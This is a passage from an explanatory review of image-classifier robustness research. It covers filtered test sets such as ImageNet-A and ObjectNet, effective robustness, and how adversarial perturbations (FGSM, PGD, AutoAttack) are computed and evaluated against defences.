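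CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A fell whenever the researchers zoomed in or out at the centre, while zooming in improved the accuracy of the networks trained only on ImageNet. One explanation in the paper is that CLIP already picks out the relevant region internally. Another is that CLIP needs some of the surroundings to identify an object, so cropping out the background would discard useful evidence along with the distractions.

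### ImageNet-Hard

Framing does not explain all of CLIP's errors. Taesiri and colleagues ran CLIP on 324 framings of each picture in ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and several other test sets, and kept only the pictures it got wrong every time. The test sets included sketches, artistic renderings, and photographs with added fog, snow or noise. ImageNet-A can have contributed few pictures, since CLIP missed only about 116 of its 7,500 at every zoom.

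The first collection had 13,925 images. The team removed 295 that were plainly unusable, such as an all-black picture labelled "great white shark". One of the researchers then marked 3,133 as doubtful, and after 41 students helped check those, the team removed another 2,280. They also dropped 370 from classes that are almost impossible to separate, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". That left 10,980 images, and the researchers estimate that 14.7% of these still have a bad label.

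In the 2023 tests, ResNet-50 got 14.7% of ImageNet-Hard right. The best model, EfficientNet-L2, used images of 800 by 800 pixels and reached 39.0%, compared with 88.4% on ordinary ImageNet. More pixels do not help by themselves, since EfficientNet-L2's accuracy dropped to 28.4% when the team used another AI model to sharpen and enlarge the pictures.

They also had the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo compare each of EfficientNet-L2's wrong answers with the correct label. It classed 39.4% of the pairs as related, such as a bucket and a barrel, and 60.6% as unrelated, such as a cloak and a jigsaw puzzle. GPT-3.5 Turbo had only the two names, so it could not check whether the picture contained something like a jigsaw puzzle. Even so, EfficientNet-L2, which has much higher resolution than ResNet-50, made many mistakes that a person would find strange.

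### ObjectNet and unusual poses

An object can also be hard to recognise because it is upside down or photographed from directly above. ImageNet-A mixes such pictures with all the others that defeated ResNet-50. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) arranged the difficulty in advance instead of selecting pictures with a filter model.

Paid workers photographed household objects in their own homes. For each picture, a program randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. The worker's phone showed an animated box with labelled sides, such as the front and top of a chair, and the worker turned the object to match it. Nearly 6,000 people took 95,824 pictures. Checkers rejected about half, many because the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object. The final set has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are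 also ImageNet classes.

On those 113 classes, six networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet's own pictures. ResNet-152, for example, got 29% right. Seven people averaged around 95% on ObjectNet, though Barbu and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. Nobody had removed the pictures that a network could recognise, so the low scores reflect how these networks do on randomly arranged household objects in general.

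Most of the difficulty remained after ResNet-152 had adjusted to the style of ObjectNet's amateur phone pictures. Barbu and colleagues retrained the network's last layer on some of these pictures. With 8 per class, accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39%, and with 64 it reached 50%. On 11 other datasets, 8 pictures per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average.

How the loss divides between room, rotation and camera angle is less certain. Barbu and colleagues report gaps of 15, 20 and 15 points, respectively, between the best and worst settings. They ranked the settings from highest accuracy to lowest separately for each class, then averaged across classes. This method produces a gap even when the setting has no effect. A typical class has about 160 pictures, or 40 per room. If a network's true accuracy were 29% in all four rooms, chance alone would produce an average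 gap of about 15 points between the best room and the worst. The overall drop of 40 to 45 points is much firmer evidence because it does not depend on any ranking.

Clutter may account for part of that drop. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that a fair test of recognition would show the object alone, whereas the tests used whole scenes with several objects. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) also describes the pictures as more cluttered than ImageNet's. The designers had given workers no instructions about clutter. When Taesiri and colleagues counted objects with a detector, they found more in both ImageNet-A and ObjectNet than in ImageNet, but the statistical evidence was overwhelming for ImageNet-A and fairly weak for ObjectNet. Accepting the most confident zoomed-in crop added 16 points on ImageNet-A but lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ObjectNet from 36.2% to 34.6%.

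Computer-generated pictures can remove clutter completely. For *Objaverse* (2022), researchers rendered three-dimensional objects in 12 random orientations against a plain background. CLIP models were much less accurate on a single random view than when a correct answer on any of the 12 views counted as a success. Allowing 12 attempts inflates accuracy, as allowing 324 crops does, so the gap exaggerates the effect of pose. But because nothing else is in the picture, the difference between correct answers at some angles and wrong ones at others must come from how the object is turned.

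### How serious the remaining mistakes are

An accuracy score counts a French horn labelled "cornet" and a cloak labelled "jigsaw puzzle" as equally wrong. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) wrote a program to sort mistakes by how understandable they are and applied it to 962 models.

The program first checks whether the model's answer and the correct label belong to the same group of similar classes, such as brass instruments. The researchers drew up 161 of these groups, based on what an untrained person might confuse. Next, the program looks for objects that are not on ImageNet's list. In one picture labelled "coral reef", the model gave a butterflyfish, which has no class of its own, the name of a similar fish. The program then looks for a class that often appears with the correct one, as when the model labels a picture of a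 ski mask "ski" although it contains no skis. Any remaining error counts as a "model failure", the most severe type.

On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the program could explain up to 85% of the errors that the best models made, after allowing for pictures with more than one correct label. On ImageNet-A, it could explain at most half. Confusion between similar classes accounted for up to 47% of the errors on living things, even though the designers had tried to avoid such classes. As models became more accurate, a smaller share of their errors was severe on both datasets.

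Classes that often appear together explained no more than 6.2% of the errors on man-made objects in ImageNet-A. This is weak evidence against background shortcuts, because the program detects a shortcut only when both things are ImageNet classes and have appeared together before. Wood, snow and grass have no ImageNet class, so it would miss most of the background cues that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

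"Model failure" also covers some errors that have an ordinary explanation. A panel of experts had earlier explained 378 mistakes by one strong model on ImageNet, and the program classed 62 of them as model failures. Wrong labels add to the total. If 10% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, as Guo's annotator found, they could cause up to half of the errors made by a model that scores 80%, and many of these would look severe.

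### How much each cause explains

Background and object size are the only causes of error that have been measured directly on ImageNet-A. In the cropping experiment by Li and colleagues, the six networks tested made 18% to 31% fewer errors once people had cropped the pictures to the objects. The strongest, EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp, went from misclassifying 55% of the pictures to 40%. Wrong labels could account for about 10 of those 40 points. The errors on the remaining 30% or so of the pictures must have other causes, such as an odd pose, poor light, something blocking the view, a misleading texture or a similar class. Results on ObjectNet make it likely that pose matters, but the evidence for texture in these photographs is still mostly individual examples.

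Some of the remaining pictures are hard for people too. Li and colleagues made a set of 3,286 cropped photographs that contain a reasonably large object but that ResNet-50 still misclassifies. They trained four volunteers on the 200 classes, and two failed a qualifying test on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The other two scored 79.5% and 76.7% on 600 of the crops, and at least one of them was right on about 92% of those crops. The best network, EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp, scored 49.6% on the full set, about 27 points below the weaker volunteer, even though cropping had removed most of the background. The networks also did worse on the crops that the volunteers found difficult.

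## What selecting against one model does to the scores

The filtering guaranteed that ResNet-50 would score close to zero on ImageNet-A. Other networks trained on the same photographs may make many of the same mistakes, so the selection could also account for part of their low scores. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) warns that a language test set built against one model may be unfairly hard for some models and not for others. A broader objection is that a set built from one model's errors exaggerates how weak classifiers are in general.

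### The score of a second model

Let *f* be the filter model and *g* another model. The filtered set holds the images that *f* got wrong, and *g*'s score is the share of them that *g* gets right:

$$P(g\text{ right}\mid f\text{ wrong})=\frac{P(g\text{ right})-P(\text{both right})}{P(f\text{ wrong})}$$

The top line is the share of all images that *g* gets right and *f* gets wrong.

Suppose there are 10,000 images and *f* is 90% accurate, so the filter keeps the 1,000 that *f* gets wrong. If *g* is also 90% accurate and shares 800 of those errors, it gets the other 200 right and scores 20%. In the formula, *g* is right on 90% of all images and both models are right on 88%, which gives 0.02 / 0.10. Both models are equally accurate on the full set, but on the filtered set *f* scores 0% and *g* scores 20%. Filtering with *g* instead would reverse the scores.

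Suppose *g* is 96% accurate and all 400 of its errors are among *f*'s 1,000. It gets 600 of the filtered images right and scores 60%. Its lead over *f* grows from 6 points on ordinary images to 60 on the filtered ones, because filtering divides the difference by *f*'s error rate of 0.10.

| Model tested | Ordinary accuracy | Errors shared with *f* | Score on filtered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* itself | 90% | 1,000 | 0% |
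| Weaker, repeats all of *f*'s errors | 80% | 1,000 | 0% |
| Equal, mostly the same errors | 90% | 800 | 20% |
| Equal, independent errors | 90% | 100 | 90% |
| Stronger, no new errors | 93% | 700 | 30% |
| Stronger, no new errors | 96% | 400 | 60% |

The score therefore depends on how much the models' errors overlap as well as how many there are. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this overlap for 66 ImageNet models with an average accuracy of 75.6%. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. If two models were each 75.6% accurate and agreed this often, each would be right on 7.5% of the images while the other was wrong. Each would then score about 31% (7.5 / 24.4) on the images the other got wrong, compared with about 76% if their errors were independent.

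In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) used the same 66 models to measure how often the weaker model of a pair is right and the stronger one wrong. This happened on less than 9% of images for every pair, and on less than 5% for 76% of pairs. It became rarer as the accuracy gap grew. So a stronger model's errors lie mostly among a weaker model's, though not entirely, as the 96% example assumed.

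For a given ordinary accuracy, a model scores higher on the filtered set when more of its errors are on images that *f* got right. If 100 of the 96% model's 400 errors were on such images, only 300 would be in the filtered set, and the model would score 70% instead of 60%.

### The bend at ResNet-50's accuracy

If a stronger model never missed an image that a weaker one got right, every model no better than *f* would score zero on the filtered set. Above *f*'s accuracy, scores would rise linearly with ordinary accuracy. If *f*'s error rate is 10%, each extra point of ordinary accuracy would add 10 points to the filtered score.

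In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models and compared their accuracy on ImageNet-A with their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on the ordinary pictures scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing on ImageNet-A. Among the most accurate models, each extra percentage point on the ordinary pictures came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A.

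That slope is close to what the formula predicts, since ordinary classifiers have an error rate of about 10% or less on these classes. The match can only be rough, because the formula assumes that both sets come from one pool, and ImageNet-A's pictures came mainly from iNaturalist and Flickr.

The early networks scored about 2% on ImageNet-A, which is lower than the overlap between typical models would suggest. Two models with the overlap that Mania and colleagues found would score about 31% on each other's errors. The strict filter probably explains much of the difference, since it also removed borderline cases that a similar network might have got right.

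Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) illustrate the steep part in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*. They tested BiT-R50x1, a ResNet-50 variant pretrained on a much larger set of images, with two ways of preparing the images. Switching from one to the other raised its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 74.0% to 80.1%. Accuracy rose by a similar amount on ImageNetV2, which was not filtered against a model, from 62.7% to 68.0%. On ImageNet-A it rose from 11.0% to 26.9%. Some of that larger gain may come from the small, central objects in ImageNet-A, which make its scores sensitive to framing.

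Taori and colleagues found that scores initially fell less on test sets collected without a filter model, but then improved more slowly. They concluded that adversarial filtering does not necessarily produce a harder distribution shift. They compare ImageNet-A with Swag, a filtered test of common sense in language. When Swag was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

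### Effective robustness

A more accurate model usually does better on every test, so a higher score under distribution shift does not by itself show greater robustness. Taori and colleagues give an example in which one model scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on a shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

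To separate the two, they defined effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

Here β is a baseline that researchers fit to standard models, those trained on ImageNet without steps to make them robust. Suppose the baseline predicts 70% on the shifted test for a model with 80% ordinary accuracy, and 81% for a model with 90%. The two models in the example would then have effective robustness of +5 and −5 points.

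The usual baseline is a straight line after a change of scale. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write it as

$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)}=w\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}+b$$

where *x* is the ordinary accuracy and the fit determines *w* and *b*. For ImageNetV2, the line accounts for nearly all the variation among the 78 standard models that Taori and colleagues tested. For ObjectNet it accounts for 95%. A model well above such a line has done something that ordinary accuracy does not explain.

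Mania and Sra proved a result that helps explain both the straight lines and the bend. They start by assuming that a stronger model is right on every image a weaker one gets right. For any three models, they then group images by which of the models get them right, leaving out images that all three get right or all three get wrong. If the shift changes each group's share of the images only moderately, the models' accuracies must lie near a straight line. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, these shares fell by at most 31% or rose by at most 38%, apart from allowances of less than one percentage point. Filtering violates this condition because it cuts the share of images that *f* gets right to zero. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted ImageNet-A with two lines that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy.

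Effective robustness is harder to interpret with a bent baseline, because the position of the bend depends on the filter model. If Hendrycks and colleagues had used ResNet-152, a stronger relative of ResNet-50, the steep part would probably have started at a higher accuracy, and the expected score for models between the two would have been much lower. On the steep part, the expected score rises 8 points for each point of ordinary accuracy, so an error of half a point in a model's ordinary accuracy changes its expected score by 4 points. A model can also beat the baseline simply because its errors differ from ResNet-50's.

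Shi and colleagues left ImageNet-A out of their comparison because filtering makes it behave differently. They also found that, even with unfiltered tests, which models appear more robust can depend on the choice of ordinary test. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on captioned photographs from the YFCC collection, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models mostly appeared more robust when the ordinary test came from ImageNet, and the ImageNet models did when it came from YFCC. A model tends to do worse on an ordinary test that does not match its training data, which lowers its expected score on the shifted test and makes its actual score look better.

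They solved this by predicting the shifted score from both ordinary accuracies at once. This reduced the apparent advantage of models like CLIP, which earlier researchers had measured against ImageNet alone. Training data may still matter, but *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that changing only the size of the training set does not change effective robustness. Taori and colleagues found the same on ImageNetV2 when they trained models on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet. More pictures of the same kind made models more accurate but did not increase their effective robustness.

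### Filtering with 18 language models

ImageNet-A was filtered with only one kind of model, so it cannot show how a different kind would change the results. Phang and colleagues studied this with language tests, filtering four datasets with each of 18 models in turn and then testing all 18 on every filtered set. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

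They used a version of AFLite, which takes the filter model's internal representation of each example, trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data, and discards the test examples that these classifiers usually get right. It repeats this until a round removes few examples. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the test examples.

Stronger filter models generally produced harder tests. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa. With the strongest filters, scores on both MNLI and SNLI fell between about 35% and 45%, where guessing would get about 33%. The ranking of the models also changed from one filter to another, but some of that may be noise, because a few examples can move a model several places when scores are this close. On the two common-sense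 tests, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

When Phang and colleagues tested a model on a set filtered with the same pretrained model, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose, a pattern that noise does not explain. They found signs of the same penalty in ANLI, a dataset for which people wrote questions to defeat a particular model. RoBERTa-Large, the target in the last two of ANLI's three rounds, scored well below chance on those two. Most other models scored around chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better.

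ImageNet-A shows signs of a similar penalty. Hendrycks and colleagues found that ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the filter model, scored 1.15%, below AlexNet's 1.77%, though ResNet-18 is much more accurate on ordinary photographs. The difference is about 47 of the 7,500 pictures, which is more than chance would easily produce. ResNet-18 probably did worse because the filter had removed the pictures that ResNets tend to get right.

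On ImageNet-A, scores are squeezed together only for models below the bend, most of which scored between 1% and 3%. Scores above the bend are spread out. The difference from Phang and colleagues' results comes from the strength of the model used as the filter. The strongest DeBERTa was at least as good as every model they tested, whereas many image classifiers are more accurate than ResNet-50, the filter for ImageNet-A. Filtering a set with the best model available would at first squeeze the scores of every model together, then spread out the scores of later models that surpassed the filter.

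The people who labelled MNLI and SNLI had agreed less on the examples that remained after filtering with stronger models. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filter model to judge how difficult a set is.

### Shared errors

The reply to the fairness objection is that networks with no part in the filtering also fail on ImageNet-A. If their errors were independent of ResNet-50's, the formula would reduce to P(*g* right), and DenseNet-121 would score as well on the selected pictures as on the unfiltered pool. It scored 2.16%. The pool was probably harder than ImageNet's own pictures, on which DenseNet-121 is about 90% accurate for these classes, but that is very unlikely to account for such a low score. Even DeiT-base, which has a different design with no convolutions, got 71.8% of the set wrong.

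Hendrycks and colleagues also tried to produce a network with different errors. They first trained a ResNet-50 on Places365, a large dataset of scene images, because earlier work suggested that networks trained on scenes learn different features from those trained on ImageNet. They then trained it on ImageNet as usual. It scored 1.56% on ImageNet-A, slightly below the 2.17% of a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet.

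Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the networks have shared weaknesses, and the results support this, though independent networks may fail on the same pictures for several reasons. The extent of the sharing is easy to overestimate from ImageNet-A, because its strict filter selected the errors that other networks were most likely to repeat. DenseNet-121 repeated about 98% of the filter models' errors on ImageNet-A. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the agreement rates measured by Mania and colleagues imply that two typical models share about 69% of their errors.

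The objection therefore applies most strongly to rankings, especially when one of the models is closely related to ResNet-50, and to using the drop from 90% to 2% to measure how fragile classifiers are. It does much less to weaken the claim that many classifiers fail on the same recognisable photographs.

### Failure rates in ordinary use

A model's overall error rate has two parts:

$$P(g\text{ wrong})=P(f\text{ wrong})\,P(g\text{ wrong}\mid f\text{ wrong})+P(f\text{ right})\,P(g\text{ wrong}\mid f\text{ right})$$

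A filtered score measures only P(*g* wrong | *f* wrong). To calculate *g*'s overall error rate, a researcher also needs to know how many pictures the filter discarded and how many of those *g* gets wrong.

For dragonflies, the filter kept 11.0% of the downloaded pictures. A network that failed on 98% of those would have an error rate of at least 10.7% on the whole pool, and possibly much higher, depending on how it did on the rest. The hand selection adds uncertainty, because the published dragonflies are not a random sample of those that passed the filter.

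The filtered set can also make a new model look better than it is, because it leaves out the model's errors on the discarded images. In the example with 10,000 images, a model with 400 errors, all among *f*'s, scores 60% on the filtered set and 96% overall. A model that made the same 400 errors plus 900 on images that *f* got right would also score 60% on the filtered set, but only 87% overall. Judging by Mania and Sra's figures, such errors are fewer in practice but not negligible. If a model is 80% accurate, and 5% of all images are ones that it gets wrong but a weaker filter model gets right, a quarter of its errors would be missing from the filtered set.

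Filtered sets are better suited to finding failures and to separating models with similar ordinary scores. On the steep part of the curve, two models that score 93% and 94% on ordinary pictures could be 8 points apart on ImageNet-A. Estimating how often a model fails requires a random sample. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the best models exceed 95% accuracy when every correct label counts, according to Peychev and colleagues, but that figure applies only to pictures like ImageNet's. The developer of an app that identifies insects would need to label a random sample of its users' photographs.

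## How small pixel changes are computed to cause errors

Computing an adversarial example requires only one image that the model gets right and, for the usual methods, access to the model's weights. A program calculates how each pixel value affects the model's loss, then shifts each value slightly in the direction that increases the loss.

### Measuring the size of a change

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, require every pixel value to stay within the range that images use, and the altered picture to be within a distance ε of the original. Researchers usually measure that distance in one of two ways. For a perturbation δ with one entry per colour value, they are

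$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

The first is the largest change to any single value. The second is the square root of the total squared change.

Each red, green and blue value in a digital image is usually a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a value from 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255 on the change to each value, often written as 0.031, lets it rise or fall by up to 8 steps. A mid-grey pixel at 128 could move to any value from 120 to 136, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range. Across a photograph, changes of this size look like faint grain, if people notice them at all.

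A change can count as small by one of the two measures but not by the other. If all 150,528 values in a picture move by 8/255, the total squared change is about 148. Turning a square of 7 by 7 pixels from black to white gives almost the same total, 147, but anyone would see the square. A limit of 8/255 on the largest change rules out the square.

Szegedy and colleagues measured a perturbation's size by the total squared change across pixels, and searched for the smallest one that would produce a chosen wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues preferred to measure the largest change to any pixel, because ordinary image files discard detail finer than 1/255 of the pixel range, so a classifier should not react to it. That argument doesn't justify a limit of 8/255, which assumes that people won't notice or care about the difference.

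### One step, then many

Training a network requires the derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's internal numbers. The same calculation can produce the derivative with respect to each pixel value, which tells an attacker whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. The full list of these derivatives is the gradient, written ∇ₓL. Goodfellow and colleagues used it in the fast gradient sign method:

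$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label and θ the network's internal numbers. The attacker runs the picture through the network to get the loss, then works backwards to get the gradient, which consists of the loss's derivative with respect to each pixel value. The attacker adds ε to a pixel value if its derivative is positive and subtracts ε if it is negative. The size of the derivative doesn't matter, because the budget limits each value separately and using less than the full ε gains nothing. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a variant for a total-squared budget, in which the attacker scales the gradient to length ε, so pixel values with larger derivatives change more.

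One step is often enough to cause an error. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single step with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of handwritten digits. A deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. That is a large change, but people could still read the digits, which are nearly pure black and white. On an ImageNet photograph, changing pixel values by about the smallest difference an image file can record was enough to change GoogLeNet's label.

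The gradient describes the loss only near the original picture, so a single large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

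The attack starts from a random point within the budget. Each step moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss, and Π moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed one. Suppose a pixel value was originally 100, the budget is 8 and α is 2, all on the 0 to 255 scale. The value can then range from 92 to 108. If it starts at 105 and the derivative stays positive, it goes to 107, then to 109, which Π reduces to 108. If the derivative then turns negative because other pixels have changed, the next step lowers the value to 106.

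A search like this could get stuck at a poor solution. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at points far apart but with very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher losses, but accepted that isolated higher peaks might exist.

### How tiny changes add up

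Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with the simplest possible model, one whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If *wᵢ* is the weight on value *i*, a perturbation changes the score by the sum of all the products *wᵢδᵢ*. An attacker who gives every δᵢ the same sign as its weight makes every product positive. With *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the score rises by

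$$\varepsilon\,m\,n=\tfrac{8}{255}\times 0.001\times 150{,}528\approx 4.7$$

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255. Most of the products cancel out, and the typical change in the score (its standard deviation) is

$$\varepsilon\,m\,\sqrt{n}=\tfrac{8}{255}\times 0.001\times 388\approx 0.012$$

Every pixel value changes by the same amount in both cases, but the aligned change has 388 times the effect. In the earlier three-class example, adding 4.7 to the score for "cat" would change the label from "dog" at 66% confidence to "cat" at 97%, while adding 0.012 would leave "dog" at 66%. Each pixel value contributes only about 0.00003 to the 4.7 total, so no single one is responsible for the error.

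The calculation explains why random noise had so little effect in the experiments by Szegedy and colleagues. When they added so much noise that people could hardly read the digits, a classifier still got 51% right. The calculation also shows that the number of inputs matters. If a picture has four times as many values and the weights stay the same size, the aligned change has four times the effect, but random noise has only twice the effect.

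Goodfellow and colleagues showed that linear models are vulnerable too, although researchers had at first suspected that deep networks were vulnerable because they are so nonlinear. With ε = 0.25, the error rate of a linear classifier trained to distinguish 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. They also attacked the averaged output of twelve networks and got an error rate of 91.1%, so the errors were not just quirks of individual networks.

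### Where real networks depart from the linear account

Many image networks are built from linear pieces. Within each piece, the output is exactly a weighted sum of the inputs, and the weights change at the borders between pieces. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) showed how to locate every border on the straight line between a picture and its altered version. If the linear explanation held exactly, both pictures would lie in the same piece, so the line would cross no borders.

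In the small networks Sotoudeh and Thakur tested, the line crossed many borders. It usually crossed more than a line of the same length in a random direction, with a median ratio of 1.36 in one set of ordinarily trained networks. They also compared the gradient at the original picture with the gradients along the line, because the borders would matter little if the weights on either side were similar. On average, the gradients differed by more than 250%.

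The results of PGD are also evidence against a purely linear account. Against a linear model, the one-step attack is already the best possible, so further steps would add nothing. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist perturbations on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and then attacked it. Its accuracy was 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. They also found successful perturbations that pointed against the gradient at the original picture.

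The effects of many small pixel changes still add up within each linear piece, and the sign method works well on ordinary networks. But the gradient at the original picture poorly predicts how the network responds to nearby pictures, so an attack that relies on it alone can miss errors.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget. When an attack fails to find an error, the image counts as correctly classified, even if a better attack would have succeeded. Weak attacks therefore make models look more robust than they are. Mądry and colleagues cite a paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of ε = 0.7 after testing only with the one-step attack. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey rectangle, which a classifier could label correctly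 only by luck.

Stronger attacks became standard, but they too could fail when a defence disrupted the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference that were supposed to withstand an attacker who knew everything about the network, and found that seven relied on hidden gradients.

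One defense, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.67 changes nothing, and raising it past 0.7 flips a digit, so the derivative is either zero or undefined. The designers had built an attack for this encoding, and the network still classified 50% of the pictures correctly. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by keeping the encoding when running the picture forward through the network but replacing it with a smooth ramp when working backward to compute the gradient.

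Another defence resized each picture by a random amount and added a border of random width. A perturbation computed for one size might not work for the next, and the designers had considered a stronger attack over many sizes computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of random sizes and borders at every step, which was enough to defeat the defence. These are some of their results for a largest-change budget of 0.031:

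| Defence | Pictures | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and borders | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the picture first | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The attacks completely broke six of the seven defences that hid gradients and partially broke the other. Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images, was one of the two approaches that did not hide gradients. Under attack, it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without thermometer encoding and less with it, so the encoding had made the network easier to attack.

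Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- A one-step attack finds more errors than a many-step attack.
- An attacker without the gradient does better than one who has it.
- Random guessing finds errors that the gradient search misses.
- Unlimited changes do not bring accuracy down to zero.
- A much larger budget does not cause many more errors.

In each case, the attacker with more information or freedom should do at least as well, because they could always copy the weaker attack.

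### AutoAttack

Even researchers who followed published guidelines sometimes overestimated robustness, because they had to tune each attack by hand. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to run without tuning. They first replaced PGD's fixed step size, which heavily affects the results. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice the budget to explore widely. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best point so far.

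Croce and Hein also changed what the attack tries to maximise. The usual loss depends on the softmax confidence, which can hide the gradient by itself. If the scores in the three-class example are multiplied by 100, they become 200, 100 and 10. The label is still "dog", but the confidence is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The loss and its gradient are then zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. When Croce and Hein found this problem in one published CIFAR-10 defence, dividing the scores by a constant made the attack far more effective.

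Their alternative uses ratios of scores. If *z_y* is the score of the correct class and *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores, the new loss is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

The difference of logits ratio loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct class's score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 2.0 and the other two classes score 1.0 and 0.1, the loss is −1.0/1.9, or about −0.53. Multiplying all three scores by 100 leaves the loss unchanged. It becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest score.

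AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with each of the two losses, then two older attacks, FAB and Square Attack. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Square Attack tries up to 5,000 random changes and uses only the model's outputs, so hiding the gradient does not stop it. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model still labels it correctly after all four attacks. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop was more than 10 percentage points.

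AutoAttack computes new images against every model but follows a fixed procedure, and Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test. Athalye and colleagues recommend that evaluators also design an attack for the particular defence. Some recent results suggest why this is still necessary. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) describes a defence applied when CLIP classifies a picture. On ImageNet and four related test sets, its average accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was 41.3% at 1/255, 43.0% at 4/255, 41.5% at 8/255 and 41.8% at 16/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, since every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 4/255. The attack must therefore have missed some errors at the larger budgets. The accuracy of MAC, an older defence in the same comparison, rose from 15.7% at 1/255 to 23.0% at 4/255.

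ReACT-CLIP was also stable under AutoAttack on nine other datasets. Its flat line matches the last warning sign on Athalye and colleagues' list but doesn't prove that its gradient is hidden, so the 41.8% is best treated as an upper limit.

### Models without defences

This doubt doesn't arise for undefended models, because the attacks succeed. *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) and *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) report tests of ordinary versions of CLIP on ImageNet, using the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack. The first row of the table is an older result from Mądry and colleagues, and the CLIP models follow from smallest to largest.

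| Model | Test | Ordinary accuracy | Attack | Budget (largest change) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
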